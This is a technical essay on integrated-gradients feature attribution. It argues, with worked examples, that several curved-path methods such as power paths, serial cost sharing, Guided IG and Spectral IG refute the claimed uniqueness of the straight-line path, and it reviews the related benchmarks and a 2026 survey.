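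The attributions have a simple formula when F is a monomial x₁^(m₁) · x₂^(m₂) · … with one factor for each variable. Let the baseline be zero and the path be γᵢ(t) = qᵢ · t^(rᵢ), where rᵢ is the exponent for variable i.

1. Along the path, F equals F(q) · t^S, where S is the sum of mₖ·rₖ over all variables.
2. The partial derivative of F with respect to xᵢ is mᵢ·F/xᵢ.
3. During a short step dt, coordinate i moves by rᵢ·xᵢ/t · dt.
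4. Multiplying the two cancels xᵢ, so variable i earns credit at the rate mᵢ·rᵢ·F/t, which is mᵢ·rᵢ·F(q) · t^(S−1).
5. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives F(q) · mᵢ·rᵢ/S.

Variable i therefore gets the share mᵢ·rᵢ/(Σmₖ·rₖ) of the total. For x₁·x₂ at (1, 1/2), the shares are 1/(1 + 1/4) = 4/5 and 1/5. The total is 1/2, so x₁ gets 0.4 and x₂ gets 0.1. For x₁²·x₂ at the same input, x₁ gets 4/9 and x₂ gets 1/18.

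On the straight line all the exponents are equal and cancel, leaving mᵢ/Σmₖ. IG therefore divides a monomial in proportion to how often each variable occurs as a factor. For x₁²·x₂ at (1, 1/2), it gives 1/3 to x₁ and 1/6 to x₂. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider this division equitable and illustrate it with a function in which one variable is raised to the 100th power and the other to the first. With both variables 2 above their baseline values, IG gives them 100/101 and 1/101 of the total. The power path gives the same shares because both variables cover the same distance. If the second variable were only 1 above its baseline value, the path's exponents would be 4 and 1, and the power path would change the shares to 400/401 and 1/401, while IG would keep them at 100/101 and 1/101.

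Any positive function of a variable's own baseline and input values can replace the squared distance as the exponent, as long as the function is the same for every variable. Tied variables then have equal exponents and move together. A constant function yields IG, and a function that gives two moving variables unequal exponents yields a curved path. There are therefore infinitely many counterexamples.

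This family also shows how little symmetry preservation restricts the credit of untied variables. Let the exponent be |qᵢ − pᵢ|^c for some fixed number c. For x₁·x₂ at (1, 1/2), the exponents are 1 and (1/2)^c, and the credit to x₁ is

A₁ = (1/2) / (1 + (1/2)^c).

With c = 0, A₁ is 1/4, the same as IG's answer, and with c = 2 it is 0.4. As c grows, A₁ approaches 1/2, the whole rise, and as c becomes very negative, A₁ approaches 0. By choosing c, a symmetry-preserving path method can therefore split the credit between these two interchangeable variables in any proportion that gives both a positive share.

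### A stronger symmetry axiom

The rule that always moves x₁ first between untied points relies on an obvious loophole, since it favours one variable only because of its position in the list. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn considered whether a stronger axiom could close it and restore IG's uniqueness.

The strong symmetry-preserving axiom applies to any function that is symmetric in two variables. If we swap the values of these variables in both the baseline and the input, their attributions must swap too.

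Suppose a bank's score is symmetric in salary and rental income, and the baseline is no income. One applicant has a salary of 1,000 and rental income of 400, and another has a salary of 400 and rental income of 1,000. The strong axiom requires the first applicant's salary to receive the same credit as the second applicant's rental income. The original condition covers only applicants whose two incomes are equal. The strong axiom includes that case, because swapping two equal incomes leaves the applicant unchanged, so salary and rental income must receive equal credit.

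This does exclude the rule that moves x₁ first. For F = x₁·x₂, that rule gives nothing to x₁ at the input (1, 1/2). The strong axiom then requires it to give nothing to x₂ at (1/2, 1), but it gives x₂ the whole 1/2.

But the strong axiom does not single out IG. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe a rule on the square [0, 2] × [0, 2] that draws straight lines between all pairs of points except two:

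- From (1, 0) to (2, 1), the path goes right to (2, 0) and then up.
- From (0, 1) to (1, 2), the path goes up to (0, 2) and then right.

These two paths are mirror images across the diagonal. On the path that starts at (1, 0), x₁ moves alone first and receives F(2, 0) − F(1, 0). On the mirrored path, x₂ moves alone first and receives F(0, 2) − F(0, 1). If F is symmetric, these amounts are equal, and the same reasoning applies to the second leg of each path. The attributions therefore swap, as the strong axiom requires, but they differ from IG's. For x₁·x₂ from (1, 0) to (2, 1), the bent path gives 0 to x₁ and 2 to x₂, while IG gives them 1/2 and 3/2.

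This rule departs from the straight line for only two pairs of points, so its attributions can change abruptly. If the input moves from (2, 1) to (2, 0.99), the path becomes a straight line and the credit to x₁ jumps from 0 to 0.495. One could exclude the rule by requiring that, for a smooth function, small changes in the baseline or input cause only small changes in the attributions.

That would still not be enough, because the power path satisfies the strong axiom without any such jump. If x₁ and x₂ swap baseline and input values with each other, they also swap exponents, so the new path mirrors the old one. A symmetric function's slope in x₁ at any point equals its slope in x₂ at the mirrored point, so the two attributions swap too. For x₁·x₂, the attributions to x₁ and x₂ are 0.4 and 0.1 at (1, 1/2), and 0.1 and 0.4 at (1/2, 1). A small change in the baseline or input values changes the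 exponents, and hence the attributions, only slightly.

Lerma and Lucas's rule also passes the test. They point out that swapping the indices 1 and 2 in their formulas gives an equivalent rule. A path rule can therefore treat all variables alike even when its paths are curved.

### Paths that turn back

All the symmetry-preserving rules described so far follow the diagonal between tied points. Monotone paths must do so to preserve symmetry, but a path that turns back can leave the diagonal and still give symmetric variables equal credit. One example, described earlier, goes out along a curve, back along the diagonal and out again along the curve's mirror image. A path with two loops shows how far such a method can depart from IG on functions that are not symmetric. The calculation below does not come from the papers discussed here, but it needs only elementary integrals.

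Start at (0, 0), with (1, 1) as the input, and travel as follows:

1. Follow the diagonal to (1/2, 1/2).
2. Go counterclockwise round the square to the lower right: down to (1/2, 0), right to (1, 0), up to (1, 1/2) and left to (1/2, 1/2).
3. Trace the mirror image of that loop: left to (0, 1/2), up to (0, 1), right to (1/2, 1) and down to (1/2, 1/2).
4. Follow the diagonal to (1, 1).

Let F be any smooth symmetric function. Each loop ends where it began, so the net change in F over the loop is zero, and the credits it gives to the two variables add up to zero. If the first loop gives −c to x₁ and c to x₂, the mirrored loop gives c to x₁ and −c to x₂, because the variables have exchanged roles. The credits from the two loops cancel, leaving only the credit from the diagonal, where each variable receives half of the change in F. The path therefore gives the tied variables equal credit for every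 smooth symmetric function, even though most of its length lies off the diagonal.

The cancellation fails for F = x₁²·x₂, which is not symmetric. The credits are A₁ = ∫ 2x₁x₂ dx₁ and A₂ = ∫ x₁² dx₂. On the first loop, the credit to x₁ is zero along the bottom, where x₂ is zero, and −3/8 on the way back along the top, where x₂ is 1/2. The credit to x₂ is −1/8 going down the left side and 1/2 going up the right side, for a total of 3/8. The mirrored loop passes through smaller values of x₁, so its credits are smaller.

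| Part of the path | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Both stretches of the diagonal | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| First loop | −3/8 | 3/8 |
| Mirrored loop | 1/8 | −1/8 |
| Total | 5/12 | 7/12 |

IG follows only the diagonal and gives 2/3 to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂. With the loops added, x₂ receives more than x₁. If the path goes round both loops three times, x₁ receives 2/3 − 3/4 = −1/12, even though increasing x₁ never lowers the function along the diagonal. Adding more circuits can move the attributions arbitrarily far from IG's.

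Stretching this single path to fit every other pair of points turns it into a path method. Tied variables are stretched in the same way, so the argument for symmetric functions still applies.

This counterexample is less damaging than the others because requiring paths to be monotone excludes it. But the power path is monotone, so the theorem still fails under that requirement.

### A curved path from economics

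Lerma and Lucas did not intend their rule for use. They call it "an artificial modification of a straight-line" and would not give up IG for curved paths without some justification. They still consider straight lines the simplest paths that provide the desired properties. Sundararajan and colleagues also gave simplicity as one of their two reasons for calling the straight line canonical, and the counterexamples do not affect that reason.

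A rule from economics, older than IG's use on neural networks, suggests that the exceptions to the theorem are not all mathematical curiosities. This weakens a reply the theorem's defenders might make, which is that the theorem is false as stated but only because of such curiosities.

Moulin and Shenker (1992), in *Serial Cost Sharing*, consider a group of people who share a technology with decreasing returns, where each further unit costs more to produce than the last. The person with the smallest demand pays an equal share of what the total would cost if everyone demanded that amount. Everyone else pays this share too, and they split equally the extra cost of raising all their demands to the second-smallest level. The remaining people split the cost of each further level in the same way, up to the largest demand.

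Suppose two people demand 1 and 3 units, and the cost is the square of the total, so the bill is 16. If both had demanded 1 unit, the cost would have been 4, so the smaller user pays half of that, or 2. The larger user pays the other 2 plus the remaining 12, or 14. IG, which economists call the Aumann-Shapley rule, charges both users the same price per unit here, so they pay 4 and 12.

The difference grows if the larger user asks for more. With demands of 1 and 5, the bill is 36. The smaller user still pays 2 under serial cost sharing, but under IG the payment rises from 4 to 6. One might reasonably want either to protect people who ask for little from the costs of those who ask for a lot or to set a single price for all, and symmetry gives no reason to prefer one aim over the other.

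Serial cost sharing is a path method. Starting from zero, all demands rise together at the same speed, and each one stops when it reaches its final level:

γᵢ(t) = min(t, qᵢ),

with t running from 0 to the largest demand. For other baselines, each variable moves from its baseline value towards its input value at the common speed and stops on arrival. The path is monotone. Tied variables start together, move together and stop together, so the rule preserves symmetry. It also meets the strong axiom, because every variable follows the same instruction.

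The path from (0, 0) to (1, 1/2) runs along the diagonal to (1/2, 1/2) and then straight to the right. For F = x₁·x₂, each variable gets a credit of 1/8 on the diagonal. On the second stretch, x₁ rises by 1/2 while x₂ stays at 1/2, which adds 1/4 to x₁'s credit. The totals are 3/8 for x₁ and 1/8 for x₂.

| Path rule, for x₁·x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 1/2) | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (IG) | 0.250 | 0.250 |
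| Lerma and Lucas | 0.229 | 0.271 |
| Power path of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| Serial cost sharing | 0.375 | 0.125 |

The rule also has a natural meaning for images. Along IG's path from black, the image is a dimmed version of the original, with every pixel at the same fraction of its final brightness. The serial path instead puts a cap on the original's brightness and gradually raises it. Changing variables at a common speed makes sense only when they have comparable units, as pixel brightnesses do.

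Economists have given serial cost sharing its own axiomatic justification. Friedman and Moulin's *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* studies methods that are additive in the cost function and satisfy the dummy axiom. Among these, the serial method is the only one that satisfies both demand monotonicity, which means that asking for more never reduces what one pays, and an upper bound on cost shares when the goods are all of the same kind. The Aumann-Shapley rule is instead characterised by invariance to changes of unit and by average cost pricing, which is the single price per unit in the example above.

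The serial path satisfies demand monotonicity because variable i receives credit only until t reaches qᵢ, and until then the positions of the other variables do not depend on qᵢ. Raising qᵢ leaves that part of the path unchanged and adds a further stretch, on which the variable's credit cannot decrease if F never falls as its variables rise.

IG lacks this property. An example is F = x₁·x₂/(x₁ + x₂), with the value 0 at the baseline (0, 0). At the input (1, 1), F is 1/2 and both methods give each variable 1/4. If x₁ rises to 3, F rises to 3/4. The serial path then gives x₁ a credit of 1/2, but IG lowers x₁'s credit from 1/4 to 3/16 and gives x₂ the other 9/16, even though only x₁ increased.

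That isn't necessarily a fault, because when x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 1, x₂ limits the output more, and a method might properly credit the limiting variable. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a clearer case, the function min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). IG credits the entire rise to x₁, which they call the critical variable. The Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over paths, gives 1/2 to each variable. They write that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

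The variables in their example are symmetric but have different values, as in the counterexamples. A single curved path can also come close to the Shapley-Shubik answer. The serial path gives each variable about half the credit if one smooths out the kink in min(x₁, x₂). So by their own account, there is room for disagreement about how to divide credit between interchangeable variables with different values, and the symmetry condition does not resolve it.

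Friedman (2004) treats serial cost sharing as a common cost-sharing method, alongside Aumann-Shapley and Shapley-Shubik, and studies all three through the paths that generate them. This paper, on which Sundararajan and colleagues relied, therefore already contained a counterexample to Theorem 1.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn recommend IG where its more distinctive properties suit the purpose. They think it unlikely that any one attribution method is best for everything, and they expect that properties suited to other contexts will rule out IG and favour a different method. The critics do not conclude that some curved path should replace the straight line.

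## The view of those who design curved paths

Lerma and Lucas saw no reason to give up straight lines without justification. Other researchers think doing so is justified because the straight line often gives noisy or misleading attributions on real networks, and they hold that one can fit the path to the model without giving up symmetry. They do not dispute the 2017 theorem, but some argue that it doesn't apply to their methods, and others prove a property they call symmetry that differs from the one in the theorem.

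### Fitting the path to the model

The position goes back to Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*. They start from a common complaint that IG scatters credit over pixels unrelated to the object in the picture. In one of their examples, the classifier's output hardly changed over the last 70 percent of the straight path from a black image to the photograph, yet the derivatives for individual pixels stayed large. The effects of these pixels nearly cancelled in the total, but IG still assigned each pixel its own credit or blame.

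Their method, Guided IG, lets the model choose the order in which the pixels change:

1. Compute the partial derivative for every pixel that has not yet reached its final brightness.
2. Select the pixels whose derivatives are closest to zero (the lowest 10 percent in their experiments).
3. Move only those pixels towards their final values.
4. Repeat until every pixel has arrived.

Pixels therefore move when they have little effect on the model's output, so they receive little credit along the way. The ideal path would have the smallest total of absolute credits, but finding it would require knowing the model's output everywhere, so the method makes the best choice at each step instead. Each pixel only moves toward its final value, so the path is monotone. The user can also make the path return to the straight line at evenly spaced points, called anchors, to keep it from straying too far.

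### Whether tied variables stay equal

Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that Guided IG preserves symmetry in the sense of the 2017 paper. Two tied variables start with equal values. If the model is symmetric in them, their partial derivatives are equal whenever their values are. The rule then selects both or neither, and if it selects both, they move at the same speed. Kapishnikov and colleagues conclude that the two variables stay equal along the whole path and receive equal credit.

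This is not quite enough for the conclusion, because two variables that move at equal speeds when their values are equal can still separate. For F = x₁·x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are x₂ and x₁. They are equal on the diagonal, so both variables move, as the proof requires. On the two-leg path through (1, 0), however, once x₁ has left zero, its derivative is still 0 while that of x₂ is positive, so the rule moves x₁ alone until it reaches 1. This path breaks the rule only at the first instant, which does not affect an integral. The rule for continuous motion therefore allows both the diagonal and the two-leg path, although the two-leg path gives x₂ all the credit.

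The published algorithm avoids the problem because it moves in separate steps and selects every pixel at or below a cut-off. Tied symmetric variables therefore take the same step every time, so the claim is correct for the algorithm in exact arithmetic.

The example also shows that the property only weakly constrains attributions at neighbouring inputs. At the input (1, 0.99), x₁ is slightly ahead after the first step, so its derivative is the smaller one and it moves alone until it reaches 1. As the steps become finer, the credit to x₁ approaches 0 and the credit to x₂ approaches 0.99. At (0.99, 1) the credits are swapped, and at (1, 1) each variable gets 1/2. IG gives each variable half the total at all three inputs.

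### Why the theorem does not apply

Guided IG follows a bent path for many models and still gives tied symmetric variables equal credit. Kapishnikov and colleagues say this does not contradict the 2017 theorem that IG is unique. In their view, IG satisfies symmetry for every function, while other paths may also satisfy it for a particular function.

The order in which one chooses the path and the function matters. In the 2017 proof, one fixes a bent path first and then looks for a symmetric function on which that path gives symmetric variables different attributions. In Guided IG, the function is given first and determines the path, so the path changes when the function does.

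For F = x₁·x₂ + x₁, again from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are x₂ + 1 and x₁. At the start these are 1 and 0, so Guided IG raises x₂ to 1 while x₁ stays at 0, then raises x₁. On this path, x₁ would get all the credit for the symmetric function x₁·x₂, which would violate symmetry. But for x₁·x₂ itself, Guided IG follows the diagonal instead.

Kapishnikov and colleagues call such methods adaptive path methods and describe them as a generalisation of path methods. These methods therefore fall outside the theorem's scope, so they cannot serve as counterexamples, and the theorem would not rule them out even if it were true.

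In return, Guided IG gives up linearity, which every path method in the 2017 sense satisfies. The function above is the sum of x₁·x₂ and x₁. For the first term, Guided IG attributes 1/2 to each variable, and for the second it attributes 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. Linearity would therefore require 3/2 for x₁ and 1/2 for x₂. But for the sum, Guided IG's path increases x₂ first, which leaves the function unchanged, and then x₁, which raises it by 2. The method therefore attributes 2 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, so adding the term x₁ reduces x₂'s attribution from 1/2 to 0.

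Guided IG does not guarantee linearity, and this can matter in practice. If a bank averages the scores of two models, the attributions for the average may differ from the average of the two sets of attributions. Kapishnikov and colleagues do not claim linearity for the method and leave additivity as a topic for further study.

### Symmetry for one function

Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, defend their method, Geodesic IG, in the same way. They cite the 2017 theorem as showing that only IG satisfies symmetry for any function, and claim symmetry for their own method on the function they want to explain. Both papers concede more than they need to, because some fixed curved path rules, such as the power path and serial cost sharing, preserve symmetry for every function.

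Preserving symmetry for one function can also be a very weak requirement, because every path meets it if the model has no pair of symmetric variables. A trained image classifier is unlikely to have such a pair, since exchanging the values of two pixels will usually change its output at least slightly. A method could follow the straight line whenever the model has a symmetric pair and any path otherwise. It would preserve symmetry for every model but put almost no restriction on the explanations of real ones. Guided IG is better than this because one simple rule produces all its paths.

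For Geodesic IG, even the limited claim runs into difficulty. A geodesic is a shortest path under some measure of length. Salek and Enguehard measure a small step by how much it changes the model's output, so the length of a path is

L = ∫₀¹ |dF(γ(t))/dt| dt,

which adds up all the rises and falls of the output along the way. Their proof of symmetry assumes that the shortest path treats symmetric variables alike. This would follow if there were only one shortest path. Swapping two tied symmetric variables turns a shortest path into its mirror image, which has the same length and the same end points. If there is only one, it must be its own mirror image, and the two variables stay equal.

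However, there are usually many geodesics. No path can be shorter than |F(q) − F(p)|, and every path along which the output never reverses has exactly this length. For x₁·x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the diagonal, the curve (t, t²) and the two-leg path all have length 1, so all three are geodesics, but only the diagonal gives the two variables equal credit. Salek and Enguehard acknowledge that geodesics are not unique in regions where the output is flat, but the product has a nonzero slope everywhere on the diagonal and the curve except at the starting point.

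They suggest that adding a small amount of ordinary distance to the measure would remove most of these ties. But if the output has a steep hill in the middle of the diagonal, the shortest paths may go around it on either side, and neither path keeps the variables equal.

The paths they compute are approximations. With two variables, they sample points, link each one to its 15 nearest neighbours and search for the shortest route through the network. A random sample is not symmetric about the diagonal, so the route may not be either. For images, they start from the straight line and use a randomised search that balances closeness to the line against the size of the gradient.

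Salek and Enguehard also make their own uniqueness claim. They propose an axiom called No-Cancellation Completeness, which requires the absolute values of the attributions to add up to the absolute change in the output, and they state that a path satisfies it if and only if the path is a geodesic. A linear function is a counterexample. For F = x₁ − x₂ from (0, 0) to (2, 1), every path attributes 2 to x₁ and −1 to x₂. The absolute values add up to 3, while the output changes by only 1. The straight line is a geodesic here, but no path satisfies the axiom.

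### Other properties called symmetry

In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) construct a curved path that does not depend on the model. For each colour channel, they use singular value decomposition to split the grid of differences between the input and the baseline into simple patterns of decreasing strength. The path adds the strongest patterns first, so the broad structure of a photograph usually appears before its fine detail. A setting ω, 0.4 by default, controls how much the stages overlap. At ω = 1 all the patterns enter together and the path is the straight line.

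Spectral IG's path depends only on the baseline and the input, so it is a path method in the 2017 sense. It satisfies linearity, and the original symmetry condition fully applies to it.

Kim and colleagues say that their method preserves the symmetry of input features, but they prove a different property. They show that if a classifier gives the same output for every picture and its mirror image, then mirroring both the picture and the baseline mirrors the attributions. They state the same for rotations by multiples of 90 degrees. This property is sensible, and IG has it too, but it concerns rearranging the whole picture, whereas the 2017 condition concerns swapping two variables while everything else stays in place.

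A picture of four pixels shows the difference. (Neither this calculation nor the small examples above come from the papers, but they follow from the published rules.) Let the baseline be black and the input be

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | 1 |
| Bottom | 1 | 1 |

Let F be the product of the two pixels on the right. They are symmetric in F, and both go from 0 to 1, so they are tied. The decomposition yields two patterns. With ω = 0.4, the stronger pattern enters during the first 40 percent of the path and raises the top right pixel to 1.1708 and the bottom right pixel to 0.7236. The weaker pattern enters later and lowers the top right pixel to 1 while it raises the bottom right pixel to 1.

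| Stage | Credit to top right | Credit to bottom right |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger pattern | 0.4236 | 0.4236 |
| Weaker pattern | −0.1472 | 0.3000 |
| Total | 0.2764 | 0.7236 |

Spectral IG thus gives one of two interchangeable, tied pixels more than twice the credit of the other. The proof does not cover this case because swapping two single pixels generally changes the strengths of the patterns, whereas reordering whole rows does not.

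Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) deliberately depart from the condition in *Causal Integrated Gradients* so that they can credit a variable's causes as well as the variable itself. For example, a protein called a transcription factor may switch on a gene. If a model reads the gene's activity, IG would give the gene all the credit, although the transcription factor started the process.

Their method, Causal IG, needs a graph that shows which variables influence which others, and an auxiliary model that predicts each variable from its causes. Suppose that x₁ influences x₂, that the auxiliary model predicts x₂ as 0.8·x₁, and that both variables go from 0 to 1. For F = x₂, IG gives all the credit to x₂, while Causal IG gives 0.8 to x₁ and leaves x₂ with 0.2, the part that x₁ does not explain. Because F does not depend on x₁, giving x₁ credit violates the dummy axiom, so Causal IG is not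 a path method in the 2017 sense.

For F = x₁ + x₂, the variables are symmetric and tied, but x₁ receives 1.8 and x₂ receives 0.2. Michiels and colleagues prove that such variables receive equal credit if they also have the same causes and effects in the graph and the auxiliary model treats them alike. They regard unequal credit in other cases as correct, because the variables play different causal roles. Linearity also holds if the models share the same graph and auxiliary model, since neither depends on F.

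Causal IG's designers describe it as routing the path along the causal graph, but they evaluate the model's derivatives at points on the straight line. The path through the input space therefore stays straight, and the method changes how the credit from that line is divided.

### What the benchmarks can show

The designers argue mainly that their paths perform better. In the comparisons below, higher scores are better, and Guided IG runs without anchors.

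| Method | Data and model | Measure | IG | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided IG | ImageNet, Inception | Match with human annotation | 0.655 | 0.712 |
| Guided IG | Open Images, ResNet | Match with human annotation | 0.557 | 0.630 |
| Guided IG | Retina photographs, Inception | Match with human annotation | 0.833 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG | Open Images, ResNet | Model's score when shown only the highlighted regions | 0.694 | 0.634 |
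| Geodesic IG | Pascal VOC, ConvNext | Drop in probability after masking top pixels | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Spectral IG | ImageNet, ResNet18 | Insertion score minus deletion score | 0.159 | 0.342 |

The first measure scores attributions by how well they predict which pixels people marked as the object, so it does not directly test whether the attributions reflect the model. On Open Images, an edge detector that ignores the model scored 0.606, better than IG. On the retina photographs, Guided IG scored below the edge detector, but using 20 anchors raised its score to 0.863, moving it ahead of IG. Anchors also turned its loss on the fourth row into a win.

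The Geodesic IG result comes from 100 images and has no confidence intervals. The method took about 14 minutes per image, compared with about a second for IG. Salek and Enguehard also tested it on artificial data with two variables, where it scored 0.531 and IG scored 0.487. That test ranks points by the sum of their absolute attributions and checks whether the top half belong to the right class. A method that always gave the whole change in output to the first variable would score very well, so the test provides no evidence about how to divide credit between the two variables.

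Spectral IG has the broadest support. It beat IG for all nine combinations of three datasets and three classifiers on the last measure, which adds or removes pixels in order of importance and records the classifier's confidence. This measure shares the old problem that altered images look unlike the training data, so Kim and colleagues also retrained a classifier on images from which they had removed the highlighted pixels. When they removed half the pixels, its accuracy fell to about 30 percent, lower than for any other method they tried.

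Even so, the gain is not due to the path alone. In a smaller test on 500 ImageNet images, Kim and colleagues changed the baseline from black to a blurred copy of the image. IG's score rose from 0.156 to 0.304 and Spectral IG's fell from 0.345 to 0.314, so the curved path's advantage shrank from 0.189 to 0.010. The amount of bending also matters. With ResNet18 on pictures of pets, Spectral IG scored 0.521 at ω = 0.4 but only 0.363 at ω = 0.6, below the straight line's 0.379.

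Zhang and colleagues ran a more direct control for their own method, which uses a generative model to supply both the starting point and the path. On a subset of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, they compared the learned path with a straight line between the same two points. The two were about equally faithful, with the straight line slightly better when pixels were deleted and the learned path slightly better when they were inserted.

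The benchmarks for Causal IG do not test its choice of path. In the first experiment the model is linear, so every path gives the same attributions. At the top of the graph, Causal IG ranked variables almost exactly by their true causal effects, and IG did much worse, entirely because Causal IG passes credit to causes. On real data from immune cells, Causal IG ranked the transcription factors behind the response higher than IG did, while IG ranked the genes whose activity had changed higher. The two methods are used for different purposes, and Michiels and colleagues say that theirs is not meant for debugging a model.

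Good results on these benchmarks can justify using a curved path for a particular task, and in that sense they are the kind of reason Lerma and Lucas wanted. They cannot show which paths preserve symmetry, because none of the benchmarks measures whether interchangeable variables receive equal credit. Spectral IG does well on them even though it does not preserve symmetry.

### The claim in a 2026 survey

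The theorem still appears in the literature without its refutation, as in the July 2026 survey by Sarpong and Commey. They list sensitivity, implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and symmetry preservation as the axioms that single out IG. They state the assumptions more carefully than most, requiring the function to be differentiable along the straight line and its gradient to be integrable there, and limiting the result to "the attribution classes considered in the cited papers".

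The claim still fails under these assumptions. The first two restrict the function so that IG's integral exists, but they do not restrict the competing paths. The survey does not name the attribution class, but in the 2017 paper it is the class of path methods. The power path belongs to this class and satisfies every axiom on the list. The survey cites the 2025 paper by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn for the same result. That paper contains the power path counterexample, but the survey mentions only its alternative characterisations of IG. Sarpong and Commey found the paper during their final checks, which may explain the omission.

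They add that each characterisation fixes both the class of methods and the path in advance. Each does fix the class, but a theorem that assumed the path would prove nothing about it. They also accept that other paths are defensible "under different axiom sets", although some curved paths satisfy the same axioms.

Their account of Guided IG contains two further errors. They write that it follows the steepest partial derivatives, when it follows the smallest. They also write that it fails to preserve symmetry because a path that depends on the gradient no longer treats the variables alike. But renaming the variables renames their derivatives in the same way, so Guided IG takes the same path under the new names. Guided IG does lose linearity because its path depends on the model.

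## First point of dispute: which functions the theorem must cover

A path method preserves symmetry if, for every symmetric function, it gives equal credit to variables that have equal values in both the input and the baseline. The theorem therefore depends on which functions count. If the class is too small, bent paths also preserve symmetry, because the class contains no function for which they give these variables unequal credit. A class that is too large includes functions with no derivatives along the straight line, and integrated gradients can't produce attributions for them.

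### How many functions it takes to expose a bend

All path methods give the same attributions for an additive function. If F = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), the partial derivative with respect to x₁ depends only on x₁, and its integral along any path from p to q is f₁(q₁) − f₁(p₁). If F is also symmetric, with p₁ = p₂ and q₁ = q₂, the two variables get equal credit on every path.

Multilinear functions, the subject of Sun and Sundararajan's 2011 paper, can contain products of different variables but no higher powers of any variable. With two variables, the symmetric ones have the form a + b(x₁ + x₂) + c·x₁x₂. Only the attributions for the product term depend on the path, so a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) preserves symmetry for these functions if it divides the unit square into two equal areas. The S-shaped curve (t, 3t² − 2t³) does this.

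The S-shaped curve breaks symmetry for the cubic F = (x₁ + x₂)³. F rises by 8, and the curve attributes 59/14 to x₁ and 53/14 to x₂. More generally, any monotone path between tied points that leaves the line x₁ = x₂ gives the two variables unequal attributions for some function of x₁ + x₂. The following argument for this does not come from the papers discussed here, and it needs no functions with kinks. Let both variables go from 0 to 1, and let F = G(x₁ + x₂) for some smooth G. Write s for the sum x₁ + x₂ and u for the difference x₁ − x₂ along the path.

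1. Both partial derivatives of F equal G′(s), so A₁ − A₂ = ∫ G′(s) du.
2. On a monotone path s stands still only when both variables do, so u is a function of s.
3. The difference u is zero at both ends. Integration by parts therefore gives A₁ − A₂ = −∫ u(s) · G″(s) ds, with s running from 0 to 2.
4. If the path leaves the diagonal, u is positive throughout some stretch of s, or negative throughout it. Choose G so that G″ is positive on that stretch and zero elsewhere. The integral is then not zero, and the two variables get unequal credit.

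Polynomials can approximate any such G″ arbitrarily closely, so some polynomial also exposes the bend. The theorem for tied variables therefore needs only polynomials. The path integral always exists for polynomials, so problems with less well-behaved functions do not affect the theorem.

Changing the class of functions would not make Theorem 1 true either. With two variables, the power path and serial cost sharing follow the diagonal whenever the variables are tied, as IG does. They therefore pass the symmetry test if and only if IG does, whichever functions the test includes.

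### Kinks that run along the path

Most networks that people want to explain are not smooth. ReLUs produce kinks, where the slope changes abruptly, and so do max-pooling layers, which replace each small block of values with the largest one. Sundararajan and colleagues deal with this in a footnote, where they require the function to be continuous everywhere and its partial derivatives to be discontinuous only on a set of measure zero (one with no area or volume). They note that networks built from sigmoids, ReLUs and pooling operators meet this condition.

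Lerma and Lucas object that completeness does not follow from it. One of their counterexamples is Cantor's staircase, a function of one variable that rises continuously from 0 to 1. It equals 1/2 on the middle third of the interval, 1/4 and 3/4 on the middle thirds of the two remaining pieces, and so on. These flat stretches have total length 1/3 + 2/9 + 4/27 + … = 1, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. IG's integral is therefore 0, although the function rises by 1.

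A network with finitely many ReLUs cannot produce such a staircase, but their other counterexample, max(x₁, x₂), is an ordinary part of image classifiers. Where x₁ = x₂, raising x₁ raises the maximum by the same amount, but lowering x₁ leaves it unchanged, so the partial derivative does not exist. These points form a line, which has no area, so max satisfies the 2017 condition. But a path has no area either, and it can lie entirely on this line.

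Lerma and Lucas therefore impose two conditions of their own:

- The function must be Lipschitz continuous. This means that some constant K limits its steepness, so that the output never changes by more than K times the distance between two inputs. Cantor's staircase fails because it climbs by 1/2ⁿ over stretches of length 1/3ⁿ, and the ratio grows without limit.
- The function must be differentiable at almost every moment of the path. On the diagonal, max fails.

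Together these conditions guarantee completeness on a smooth path. The output F(γ(t)) is then a Lipschitz function of t, so its change along the path equals the integral of its derivative. At almost every t, the chain rule splits that derivative into one term for each variable. Rademacher's theorem ensures that a Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere in the plane, but the exceptions could include every point of a particular line, so the second condition is necessary.

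Most kinks do not affect IG. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) has a kink where x₁ + x₂ = 1, but the diagonal crosses it at a single point, which does not change the integral. Symmetric functions such as max, min and |x₁ − x₂| are a problem because their kinks run along the diagonal. IG is therefore undefined for these functions on the line where the symmetry condition compares tied variables. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn make the same point about max with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1).

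This can happen in real images. If a photograph contains a patch of uniform grey and the baseline is black, the patch's pixels stay as bright as one another along the straight path. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so it produces equal values inside the patch. If a max-pooling layer follows, its blocks inside the patch contain ties along the whole path.

Some bent paths give attributions for max, which the straight line cannot do because max has no gradient where x₁ = x₂. On the first half of the S-shaped curve, x₁ is larger, so max equals x₁ and x₁ gets the whole rise of 1/2. On the second half, x₂ is larger and gets the other 1/2. The two attributions are equal, as symmetry requires, even though the same curve gives x₁ and x₂ unequal attributions for (x₁ + x₂)³.

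| Functions in the test | Monotone paths from (0, 0) to (1, 1) that pass |
|---|---|
| Additive functions | All |
| Multilinear functions | Those that divide the unit square into equal areas |
| Polynomials | Only the diagonal |
| Polynomials and max(x₁, x₂) | None |

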